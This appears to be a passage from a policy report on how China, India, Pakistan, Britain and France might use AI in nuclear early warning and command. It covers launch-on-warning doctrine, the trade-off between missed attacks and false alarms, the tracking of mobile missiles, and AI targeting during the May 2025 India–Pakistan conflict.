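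China's 2015 military strategy paper already used similar wording, giving priority to early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Zhao (2015), in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, took this as a sign that China might be developing an early warning system for its nuclear forces. The official language has hardly changed since then, despite major changes in hardware. "Rapid response" could mean launching while incoming missiles are still in the air or soon after the first explosions.

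Military textbooks are more explicit. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the army's Academy of Military Science, includes a passage on launching a counterattack after the enemy has launched nuclear missiles but before they explode. A 2020 textbook of the same name omits the passage but still calls for a high state of alert. Cheng thinks the omission suggests that China wants the option to launch early without committing to it. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university have published several papers that treat "early warning counterstrike" as an established type of operation. These texts show what officers study, but they are not orders or government policy.

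American agencies have become more confident that China is adopting such a posture. In 2019 the Pentagon noted Chinese military interest in launching on warning but called it an aspiration. In 2023 it said China was implementing an early warning counterstrike posture. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in 2024 that China was bringing its newer silos into this posture, though Cheng says outsiders don't know how many. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China's radars and infrared satellites enable it to counterstrike before an enemy's first strike can detonate.

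These agencies have secret intelligence that may support their view. The evidence they have made public mostly shows what China could do. China has the sensors and the silos, but it has not published a rule for when a warning would lead to a launch, and its leaders may not have settled on one.

### Whether launch on warning breaks no first use

The Chinese case for launch on warning is that an enemy that has fired nuclear missiles has already used nuclear weapons, so a counterattack is retaliation even if it begins before the first explosion. This view appears in the 2013 textbook, and the Rocket Force papers also assume that the enemy strikes first.

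Fu Cong, who then ran the foreign ministry's arms control department, took the opposite view in 2019. He said launch on warning would violate a no-first-use policy and called on all nuclear-armed states to abandon it. He was speaking as a diplomat, China then had few means of launching on warning, and his obvious targets were Washington and Moscow. Still, this is the clearest statement a Chinese official has made on the question, and Beijing has not publicly reconciled it with the textbook.

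Both sides could agree about a real nuclear attack and still disagree about what a sensor can establish. To keep its no-first-use promise, China would have to know before retaliating that someone had launched missiles, that they were heading for China and that they carried nuclear warheads. Satellites and radars can help establish the first two, but they cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. Software might recognise an American Trident from its plume and trajectory, which would nearly settle the question because Tridents carry only nuclear warheads. Recognising a missile or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons would not show which it was carrying.

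A war over Taiwan could easily test China's no-first-use promise. The United States might fire conventional missiles at Chinese missile bases, some of which house the DF-26, whose crews can switch between conventional and nuclear warheads. If China mistook that for the start of a nuclear attack and launched its own nuclear missiles, it would have used nuclear weapons first by any definition. The 2013 passage allows a launch only after "truly ascertaining" that nuclear missiles are on the way. If China takes that condition seriously, it should want AI that is very good at avoiding false alarms. This is the most direct way a no-first-use promise could shape a warning system.

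Many American officials doubt that China would keep its no-first-use promise in a war. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of Strategic Command, said he could drive a truck through it. Under a 2004 Chinese manual, China might lower its threshold for nuclear deterrence (apparently, for making nuclear threats) in situations that include conventional attacks on nuclear plants or major cities. The hawkish Washington think tank FDD (2026) cites the Pentagon's 2025 finding that China probably also wants its arsenal to deter and respond to conventional conflicts.

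Cheng tests these doubts against five signs that China might be giving up the promise. She finds two of them: China has put more warheads on missiles and raised its alert level. Both would also fit a country that wanted to retaliate faster. She finds no good evidence of the other three, which are exercises that begin with Chinese first use, official statements that leave the promise out, and growing calls to drop it. She concludes that China probably still holds to no first use but might abandon it if the regime's survival were at stake. This is a fair summary of the evidence, though nobody could test the claim about regime survival before such a crisis.

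In a late 2026 study based on Chinese-language sources, Zhang argues that China has kept the strategy it had when it built its earlier force against the Soviet Union. After 2011, its leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and they worried that American weapons and missile defences would leave China unable to strike back. On this account, faster warning is another way to protect China's ability to retaliate.

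*Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao 2026) focuses more on why the two governments misread each other. Zhao writes that Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear state is by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it seeks to win a nuclear war. Launch on warning, at least as the 2013 textbook describes it, would not count as aggressive by either standard, so Chinese officials may not see why it alarms anyone. American strategists, by contrast, expect China to behave like any other nuclear power and threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war. They see a force that can launch in minutes as well suited to such threats.

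Zhao has also observed that many top officials and experts in China know little about the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. If so, Fu Cong and the textbook writers may not have known what the leadership would do, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any Chinese text.

### The fear of missing an attack

In 2018 Saalman analysed 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. She found that the writers mainly wanted to avoid missing attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Richter and Tom (2026) use her finding in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* to support a broader argument that China prizes speed over safeguards.

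The finding matters because tuning a detector to miss fewer attacks also makes it raise more false alarms. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical detector during a crisis, assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack each day.

| Setting | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 in 10 | 1 day in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| Sensitive | 1 in 1,000 | 1 day in 1,000 | 0.50 |

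An engineer who fears missed attacks will prefer the sensitive setting because it misses a hundredth as many. But it raises a false alarm about every three years, and in a crisis its alarms are no more likely to be real than false.

Whether that is dangerous depends on what China does after an alarm. A 0.50 chance of attack is enough reason to send mobile launchers out of their garrisons and move leaders to shelter, but far too weak a reason to launch. China could use the sensitive setting for these precautions and require much stronger evidence before launching, and a patient state that fears a surprise attack should probably do so. Even then, American satellites would detect the launchers leaving, and in a crisis American officers might interpret this as preparation for an attack.

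Doubts about whether enough missiles would survive explain Saalman's finding better than the no-first-use promise, which by itself would predict the opposite fear. Another explanation is that China had very few warning satellites in 2018, and engineers building a network from almost nothing will naturally worry first about what it might miss. A count of technical papers cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it is weak evidence of what the leadership wants.

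Chinese researchers have studied false alarms. Richter and Tom cite two studies from the Air Force Early Warning Academy on what causes them in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and another study on combining several scans before declaring a target. A writer in the *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely.

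Richter and Tom find no proposal in this literature for a rule such as requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. Instead, they find enthusiasm for software that fuses sensor data. Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in western China, designed a system that combines sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other military researchers have used neural networks to merge several measured features of a missile into one result. A combined result can be more accurate than one from any single sensor, but it can hide disagreement between sensors.

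On the timetable above, waiting for radar to confirm a satellite's alarm would use up almost all of China's 18 minutes. This helps explain the appeal of software that could make the satellite data convincing on their own. Leaders could start deciding much sooner, but they would lose the only independent check on the alarm.

Richter and Tom conclude that China is probably not prioritizing a strict two-sensor rule, though they say they cannot be sure. The evidence is thin. The American rule is public because the United States publishes a lot, but China would have no reason to print its own in an engineering journal. Their stronger evidence, cited from a November 2025 US National Defense University paper, is that a Rocket Force research director was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. They do not identify the measures, which may have been trivial, or who gave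 the praise. If it came from within the Chinese military, it suggests that the military values speed highly.

### The hunt for mobile missiles

Chinese writers also fear that AI will let the United States find the missiles China has hidden. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy made an early version of this argument in a 2018 study, which Saalman summarises. They argued that AI could upset deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. They wrote that American tracking of mobile launchers already worried China and Russia, and that uncrewed weapons could make an attack less risky for the attacker.

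They reasoned that a government that doubts its missiles will survive may feel it must either launch too early or risk losing the war. It might also rush unsafe AI into service to keep up. They suggested that the defender could attack the enemy's sensors, deceive its analysts or use adversarial networks, a kind of AI that can generate data to fool other AI. They admitted that these measures could themselves cause accidental escalation.

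The same study also discussed hopeful possibilities that later accounts often leave out. Better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. A country could also respond to the threat with stronger silos. China built many silos soon afterwards, though nobody has shown that the study influenced that decision.

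By 2026 the fear was widespread. Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and reported in November that military researchers expected AI to help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays his findings. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes similar concerns in Chinese journals, including that AI would improve American missile defences and expose launch sites on land and at sea.

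The figure that drew the most attention in Buckley's article comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, who wrote that the United States could compress its decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". They were projecting how quickly Americans might decide, not reporting the tested performance of a system or estimating a missile's flight time or how long Chinese leaders would have to respond. Their projection is hard to reconcile with American procedure for nuclear weapons, in which the president consults advisers and then personally orders a strike. Ninety seconds is more believable for choosing a target in a conventional war.

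Even if the Americans could decide that fast, they would still have to hit a moving launcher. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher and then loses it. The launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction until a weapon arrives, and each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The table gives the rough number of warheads needed to cover everywhere the launcher might be.

| Flight time of the weapon | 15-minute decision | 90-second decision |
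|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, from the United States | 100 | 49 |
| 10 minutes, from nearby | 31 | 7 |

Deciding faster helps the attacker a good deal, and having a weapon nearby helps more. But even in the best case, the attacker needs seven warheads for one truck. One would be enough if the satellite never lost the truck and could steer the weapon towards it. AI therefore threatens China's mobile missiles mainly by making continuous tracking easier, and much less by speeding up decisions. These warhead counts are crude. Accounting for heavy launchers keeping to roads would lower them, while accounting for tunnels and decoys would raise them.

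Tracking mobile launchers continuously is very difficult. Software can search images far faster than people can and learn to tell a launcher from a lorry, but it cannot find a launcher when no sensor is overhead or when the launcher is inside a mountain. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Sensors and software have improved greatly since then, and Yuan cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026 as a demonstration of AI in fast-moving war. But China is much larger than Iraq or Iran, and its air defences would keep many aircraft and drones at a distance.

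The United States is therefore unlikely to be confident soon that it could destroy every Chinese missile. The CSIS model supports this conclusion. If the expected number of surviving missiles is about 2.5, and each survives or is destroyed independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 92%. No sensible president would attack with only an 8% chance of destroying them all. The independence assumption may overstate the chance that at least one survives, since a tracking method that worked against one launcher would probably work against many.

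The same estimate looks frightening from Beijing, because American missile defences would have only two or three missiles to stop. Zhang names the combination of counterforce weapons and missile defences as the main reason for the buildup. Even if Chinese planners doubt that AI will find every missile, they have reason to worry if they believe it could reduce the number of survivors to what the defences can handle. The Tsinghua study made a similar argument in 2018.

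Submarines could ease this fear, and China is working on them. Kristensen and colleagues describe a test on 6 July 2026 in which a missile launched from a submarine flew more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. A missile with that range could not reach the continental United States from waters near China, but the Pentagon believes China has already moved its submarines to a longer-range missile. CSIS judges that the submarine force would probably not survive an attack either, and notes that China keeps only one of its six submarines deployed at a time. Until the force is more likely to survive, China has to rely mainly on its land-based missiles to retaliate, and the case for launching them early will remain strong.

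### AI in Chinese warning and command

There is much stronger evidence of Chinese research on AI for nuclear warning than of the Rocket Force or its commanders using the results.

| Reported use | Source of the evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles | Papers by military researchers, cited by Richter and Tom | Strong for research; nothing public on use in service |
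| Telling real alarms from false ones | Chinese analysts, cited by Richter and Tom | Shows what analysts hope for |
| Decision-making and situational awareness in radars and early warning platforms | Technical, media and industry reports, surveyed by Saalman | Moderate; the kind of AI is often unclear |
| Decision support for commanders | Chinese military writings and outside studies, surveyed by Yuan | Good for conventional forces; nuclear use is an inference |
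| Tracking American submarines | An outside study, quoted by Yuan | Sensors reportedly in place; worldwide tracking is still a goal |
| Automatic retaliation | None | Richter and Tom think it unlikely |

Yuan lists early warning, command and control, and decision-making among the uses of AI that interest the Chinese military, for both conventional and nuclear forces. He also finds Chinese writers who warn that scarce or biased data may make AI's assessments inaccurate and that hackers could manipulate it. Some worry that neither side could predict what the other's AI would recommend in a crisis. China has joined the United States in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such control would rule out automatic retaliation but none of the other uses in the table.

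Saalman cautions that Chinese studies of military AI draw heavily on Western writing and often discuss American systems. A Chinese paper about AI in nuclear command may therefore be a plan, a response to an American programme or simply a summary of American debates. The fusion papers are better evidence because they describe systems that their authors were trying to design.

The command structure would make any error in such a system harder to catch. Saalman cites a study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute that found nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint commands. This saves time and removes people who might object. Cheng expects Xi Jinping to keep launch authority to himself, given his repeated purges of the Rocket Force's leadership. A leader who distrusts his officers might prefer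 a machine's assessment to theirs, and an officer who has seen his superiors purged might be slow to contradict it. Both possibilities are speculative, but they are reasons to care whether Chinese operators can still see each sensor's reports separately.

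## India and Pakistan: opposite doctrines, short warning

With working satellites, Chinese leaders might have 18 minutes to decide how to answer an American missile. Indian and Pakistani leaders would have about a minute at best if the other country fired at their capital. India, like China, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but Pakistan refuses to make that promise. Because the two countries are in the same region and face similar missile flight times, comparing them is the closest thing to a test of whether doctrine alone changes what a state wants from AI.

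### Two doctrines that meet on the battlefield

The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2003) summarised India's doctrine in a statement that no later government has replaced. India will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", and this retaliation will be "massive". Only civilian leaders can order it, through a Nuclear Command Authority. The authority's Political Council decides, and its Executive Council, led by the national security adviser, advises it and carries out its orders. The cabinet's security committee also approved alternate chains of command "in all eventualities", presumably because it feared a strike on the country's leadership.

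India also keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a "major" biological or chemical attack, without defining "major". Unlike a nuclear explosion, an engineered disease could look like a natural outbreak for weeks. To use this exception responsibly, India would need help working out what had happened and who had done it, and speed would matter very little.

Pakistan has published no doctrine. The best guide is Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who founded the Strategic Plans Division, the body that runs the arsenal, and who now advises the National Command Authority. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". The main reason is India's much stronger conventional forces. Pakistani planners believe India has a plan, called Cold Start, to attack with conventional forces so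 quickly that Pakistan would not respond with nuclear weapons. Kidwai has described eight or nine Indian brigades, or 32,000 to 36,000 troops, entering Pakistan within two to four days. Pakistan responded by developing Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 60 kilometres.

India promises massive retaliation for a nuclear attack on its forces "anywhere", which would include a Nasr strike on Indian tanks inside Pakistan. Noor (2023), in *Pakistan's Evolving Nuclear Doctrine*, doubts that such a strike would gain Pakistan much militarily and warns that it would give India a justification for retaliating. But India's threat is also hard to believe, because its leaders would have to destroy Pakistani cities over one small weapon, knowing that Pakistan could destroy Indian cities in return.

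### A warning too short to use

Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated that a ballistic missile could fly between India and Pakistan in as little as 300 seconds. They found that ground radars and infrared satellites would give about the same warning time, whereas for Russia a satellite could add about 13 minutes.

Scientific American reports that a radar like one India bought from Israel could plot a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch, which leaves 190 seconds of a 300-second flight. If crews needed three minutes to receive an order and fire, the prime minister would have ten seconds to decide. If AI halved the radar's time, the prime minister would have about a minute, still far less than the eight minutes American specialists once took to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false.

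Arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis gives slightly longer flight times in an analysis for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), but still thinks a warning would be extremely unlikely to reach either prime minister before the missile landed.

The way both countries have stored their weapons is another obstacle. A former head of Pakistan's missile development organisation said in 2013 that Pakistan kept each warhead in three or four parts at different sites and would assemble it "only at the eleventh hour". Outside analysts long believed that India also kept its warheads apart from its missiles. A force stored this way, like China's older force, can't launch on warning.

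A state that insisted on doing so would have to keep its missiles ready and let a machine respond. Mian and colleagues concluded that any response would have to be "predetermined and automatic", with a significant likelihood of accidental war. If both countries built such systems and each system raised a false alarm one day in 100,000, the rate used earlier, one of the countries would start a war by mistake about once every 137 years on average. The chance of this happening within thirty years would be roughly 20%.

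*When early warning is no warning* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2004) therefore proposed that both countries agree not to install early warning systems. That would be difficult now, because missile defence needs the same radars. A warning of even two minutes could also help a government move a leader to shelter or alert a successor.

India is much larger than Pakistan, so it can base its missiles farther away, and its cruise missiles are faster. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* puts the flight time of India's supersonic BrahMos into Pakistan at two to five minutes, compared with ten to fifteen minutes for Pakistan's subsonic missiles in the other direction. India also plans against China, and its modernisation increasingly focuses on weapons that can reach all of China, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys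 some for first time* (2026). Some of what India wants from AI may therefore have little to do with Pakistan.

### Where their needs would differ

Neither government has said what it wants from AI in nuclear command, so their needs have to be inferred from their doctrines and forces. Both would benefit from AI that helps orders get through after a first strike. Khan (2019) notes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* that Pakistan's system has to handle sudden shifts from peace to crisis to war, as well as new cyber threats. India would need the same help, particularly to reach its submarines.

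Doctrine makes a bigger difference on the battlefield. Before using Nasr, Pakistani leaders would have to judge whether an Indian attack was a raid or the start of an invasion. Software could combine drone video, radar tracks and intercepted signals to estimate how many brigades had crossed the border and where they were heading. The leaders would have hours or days to decide, since an army advancing 20 kilometres a day would need three days to cover Nasr's range. They would most need to know how far India meant to go, which AI could only infer from troop movements.

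Pakistan would still be under pressure to decide early, because Nasr launchers have to be close to the fighting, where Indian forces could destroy or overrun them. Noor writes that Pakistan has promised to keep all its missiles, including Nasr, under central control. If India jammed the links to the launchers, Pakistan would have to either lose the use of them or let local commanders decide whether to fire. AI that kept the links open would make it easier to keep that decision in Islamabad. This is a stabilising use of AI, even though it supports a first-use doctrine.

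India has no equivalent decision to make if it follows its published doctrine. After a Nasr strike, its leaders would need to confirm what had exploded and who had fired it, and the doctrine then prescribes massive retaliation. But a prime minister might want a smaller response. India would then have the same use as the Pentagon for software that proposes limited strikes and predicts the enemy's reaction. There is no public evidence that India is developing such software for nuclear use.

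### Indian silence and Pakistani proposals

The Indian officials who refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman did so in interviews in 2018, but little in the public record since then suggests that the government has become more open. In a 2023 article that Saalman cites, Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, urged India to declare that it would not let AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. India had not made this pledge when she completed her survey.

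Saalman found more about AI in the factories, aircraft and ships around the nuclear force. In February 2025 the director of India's missile development laboratory said it was using AI to streamline production of the Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Agni and Prithvi can carry nuclear warheads. Saalman also describes Akash as nuclear, but it is an air-defence missile. Her survey also covers faster image processing on Rafale fighters, software that monitors warships' onboard systems, and Indrajaal, a defence against drones. None of these uses involves assessing a nuclear warning or sending a launch order. In the SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) assume that AI is used in nuclear command worldwide mainly for support work such as predictive maintenance and training.

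Pakistan has been much more vocal. In a submission to the United Nations, it warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to miscalculation and accidents. It supported human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle. It also proposed negotiations on banning the use of AI to attack NC3 systems or manipulate data, and on restraining AI capabilities that could lead to pre-emptive strikes.

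Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, raised the subject at the Security Council in September 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability* (2025). A month later, Pakistan asked a General Assembly committee how an AI-driven command system would react to a high-speed missile. None of these statements describes Pakistan's own nuclear command system, so they are evidence of what Pakistan fears and wants others to do, not of how it uses AI.

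Pakistan is the one campaigning for human control, which is the reverse of what the two countries' doctrines would suggest. A pledge of human control should restrict India very little, since it plans only to retaliate. The balance of power explains Pakistan's position better than doctrine does. India has more money, better surveillance and a larger technology industry, so limits on AI for finding and attacking nuclear forces would constrain it more than Pakistan. This explanation is an inference, and Pakistan may also sincerely fear an accident.

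### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India began missile and air strikes that it called Operation Sindoor. The two countries exchanged strikes until a ceasefire on 10 May.

ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports the most detailed account of AI in the conflict, a briefing by the Indian general Rajiv Kumar Sahni. The army combined 23 applications into a picture of the battlefield. It trained a model on 26 years of data about Pakistani military movements and added live information to predict where particular guns or missile units would be. Sahni claimed 94% accuracy and said a human remained in the loop. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* adds that the navy and air force could use the same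 data, and that another program forecast the weather up to 200 kilometres into enemy territory for long-range missile fire.

The reported use of these programs is credible because a senior officer named them and explained their purpose. The accuracy figure is much less credible because he did not explain how the army measured it. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, take the figure to mean that one strike in seventeen could be wrong. But Sahni was describing how well the software located equipment, and an officer could still have rejected a bad location before anyone fired.

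Most other accounts come from governments describing their own successes. Press reports compiled by India's defence research agency (DRDO, 2025) quote official sources on Indian attacks with loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. India's Press Information Bureau lists Turkish-made drones and long-range rockets among the Pakistani weapons India recovered. There is no comparably detailed account of Pakistani AI.

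| System | Used by | Account from | Evidence of AI | Nuclear connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software to locate guns and missile units | India | Indian Army | Claimed in some detail | Could help track missile launchers |
| Harop and other loitering munitions | India | Indian official sources | Some autonomy; how operators used it is unclear | None known |
| BrahMos cruise missile | India | Pakistani officials and Indian press | None public | Pakistan calls it dual-capable |
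| Turkish-made drones and long-range rockets | Pakistan | Indian government | None in that account | None known |
| Fake audio of a commander declaring a nuclear alert | Unknown | Nazir and Imtiaz | AI-generated, by their account | Imitated a nuclear announcement |

BrahMos missiles put the most direct pressure on nuclear decisions. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) reports that Rana Sanaullah, the adviser who said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess a BrahMos, was talking about one aimed at Nur Khan air base. The base is in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. BrahMos flies at about a kilometre per second, so it would cover 30 to 45 kilometres in that time. Ground radar can detect a missile flying just above the terrain from about that far away, so his figure is plausible. But he is a politician who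 spoke nearly two months after the Indian attack, and he had reason to stress how dangerous it was.

Software that recognised a BrahMos missile could not have identified its warhead, as with China's DF-26. India has never said that BrahMos has a nuclear role. *Crisis by confusion*, a paper from the Pakistani think tank CISS, argues that uncertainty about the warhead would force Pakistan to plan for the worst. That did not happen in March 2022, when a BrahMos flew into Pakistan and India said it had launched the missile by accident. Pakistan did not fire back. A nuclear attack was very unlikely in peacetime, and even less likely with a single missile. Pakistan had less reason for such confidence in May 2025, when India was firing many missiles, although all of them proved to be conventional.

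If Pakistan's warheads were stored separately from their delivery systems, 45 seconds was far too short to launch one, however alarming the judgement made in that time. Separate storage would offer less protection against a hasty launch if Pakistan responded to such strikes by assembling its weapons earlier in the next crisis.

India also hit bases with nuclear connections. Kristensen and colleagues describe repair contracts that show damage at Sargodha, where outside analysts once thought the F-16s had a nuclear role. The complex includes the Kirana Hills, where underground facilities have historical links to the nuclear programme. Local videos suggested an explosion there, but an Indian air marshal denied targeting the site, and the explosion may have been unintentional. A targeting program that selects an airfield because of its runway may not show the user that the enemy could see the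 strike as an attack on its nuclear forces.

Pakistan's prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May, but the defence minister later said that it had never taken place. A study by Christopher Clary, which Kristensen and colleagues quote, found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises between the two countries. There is no public evidence that either side used AI in its nuclear command during the conflict. AI did make conventional attacks faster and more precise, and Pakistani leaders then had to interpret those attacks.

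### Readiness and the promise not to go first

India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first has been in doubt since it published its doctrine. In January 2003 a newspaper reported that India's National Security Advisory Board had urged the government to reconsider the policy. According to Dawn, the defence minister, George Fernandes, replied that India would keep it because the country could strike back after a nuclear attack. In 2019 Rajnath Singh, then defence minister, said India had strictly followed the promise but that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

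Noor goes further and writes that India is considering pre-emptive strikes on Pakistan's nuclear forces, but she gives little evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) took nearly the opposite view, finding that India kept a "remarkably conservative" nuclear posture because its conventional forces were strong enough to make early nuclear use unnecessary.

India's nuclear forces have since become more ready. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) judged that India seemed to be attaching some warheads to missiles in advance. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* reports SIPRI's estimate that by January 2026 India may have put a few warheads on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. In April 2026 India commissioned a third missile submarine, which the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls a crucial threshold for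 keeping one at sea at all times. IMPRI's *India's Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads* notes that the Indian government has acknowledged neither the warhead deployment nor any change in doctrine.

The submarines fit a no-first-use policy well. They must carry complete weapons to be useful, and they let India wait before retaliating after an attack. Land-based missiles are more ambiguous. India has begun sealing some in canisters, which could hold a missile with its warhead already attached. Crews could then move and launch it quickly, either after an attack or before one.

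A disarming first strike would require India to find nearly every Pakistani nuclear launcher. Sahni's figure of 94% accuracy is excellent for artillery but far too low for this. If Pakistan dispersed 50 launchers and Indian software could locate each with 94% reliability, independently of the others, India would expect to miss three and would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 50. It would then still have to destroy the launchers it found.

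A minister in a crisis might find the 94% figure more reassuring than it should be. Pakistan warned in its UN submission that AI surveillance could give states considering such strikes "a false sense of confidence". Pakistan also has to plan for the chance that India's tracking improves. In response, Pakistan could disperse its launchers and assemble its warheads earlier in a crisis, which would make the weapons harder to destroy but easier to launch by mistake.

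## United Kingdom and France: first use allowed, speed not needed

Britain and France, like Pakistan, refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first. There is very little sign that either wants AI that speeds up decisions, though Saltini suggested that allowing first use makes a government want it. British submarines on patrol are at "several days' notice to fire", according to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), which Britain submitted to a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting. By contrast, a Pakistani official counted the time for judging an incoming missile in seconds.

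### British missiles that can wait

Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and it keeps the exact conditions vague. It was more specific in 2002 and 2003, when, according to the Arms Control Association, the government said it might use them against "rogue states" that used weapons of mass destruction on British troops. Weapons of mass destruction include chemical weapons, so this was a threat of nuclear first use. Today Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it reserves the right to review that promise if chemical or biological weapons, or unspecified "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", make it necessary.

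British minister Carns (2026) said in *China*, a written answer to parliament, that the government does not believe China's no-first-use policy is credible, because a nuclear-armed state would almost certainly be willing to use its weapons in extreme circumstances.

Britain has four missile submarines, keeps at least one at sea at all times, and has no other nuclear weapons of its own. An attack could destroy the boats in port, but an early launch from the boat on patrol would not save them. The loss from waiting through a real attack, W in the earlier formula, is therefore close to zero, and the threshold for launching on a warning is close to 1. Britain can keep its notice to fire long because its enemies do not know where the submarine on patrol is. The notice is a policy, though, and a government could shorten it in a crisis.

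A decapitation strike could still leave the submarine without orders. For that case, each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, and each submarine carries one in a safe. The commander opens it only if the British state appears to have been destroyed. Most of the detail about the letters comes from former officials and the historian Peter Hennessy, who say the prime minister's options include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the boat under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office.

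The letters serve the same purpose as Russia's Perimeter system with much less machinery. Leaders don't have to launch before they are killed, because their orders can still be carried out afterwards. But a prime minister writes the letter in peacetime, without knowing who will attack or why, and the commander can't ask for clarification. The commander also has to be sure that London has been destroyed, and that broken or jammed transmitters aren't causing the silence. The commander could have days or weeks to check. AI that kept the transmitters working, or helped to establish who had attacked, would be far more useful to Britain than AI that saved five minutes.

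### One French warning

French doctrine sounds more urgent. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a brochure updated in June 2026, says that if a state misjudged France's vital interests and attacked them, France could carry out a nuclear warning strike. The strike would show the attacker that the nature of the conflict had changed and give it a last chance to stop. France would not have to carry out the strike, would do so only once, and would not be seeking a military advantage.

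France deliberately leaves its vital interests undefined. The idea that events outside French territory can affect those interests goes back to a 1972 white paper, according to Fayet (2026) in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*. An invasion of a neighbour might therefore affect those interests.

A warning strike after a conventional attack would be first use, but it would not have to be quick, because the French president would be watching the war go badly over days or weeks. The president would have to judge whether the enemy meant to stop and which target it would recognise as a warning, and both judgments would be hard. Software that predicts an opponent's reactions might help with both, as Peters hopes it would in Washington. But France faces a much simpler choice than the Pentagon, because President Macron (2026) again rejected any graduated nuclear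 response in his speech of 2 March, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*. A French president has only one warning to give or withhold, and so does not need a program to sort through many combinations of limited strikes.

Permission to use nuclear weapons first is therefore too broad a category to predict much about a state's demand for AI. The purpose of first use may shape that demand more. A state that wants to destroy enemy missiles on the ground has to strike before they are launched or moved, whereas a French warning strike has no such deadline.

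The president alone can order a French nuclear strike. The prime minister is separately responsible for ensuring that the weapons are intact and that nobody can use them without the president's instructions. France also has nuclear-armed Rafale fighters, and it can ready them in visible steps: holding them at their bases, moving them to nuclear airfields, fitting the missiles and launching the aircraft. The aircraft can turn back until the president gives the final order. A raid flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes about an hour and a half to cover 1,400 kilometres, so the president could keep deliberating after take-off.

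### Warning data from allies

Britain has no infrared satellites to detect missile launches. Its main sensor is the radar at RAF Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which is part of the American warning network. The first alert of a distant launch would normally come from American satellites. If the United States used AI to fuse that data, errors caused by a software fault could reach London even if Britain had put no AI in its own system. Fylingdales could check the warning, but only once any missiles had risen above its horizon. Britain's posture limits the harm from a false alarm, which might send the prime minister to a shelter or another submarine to sea but should not lead to a launch.

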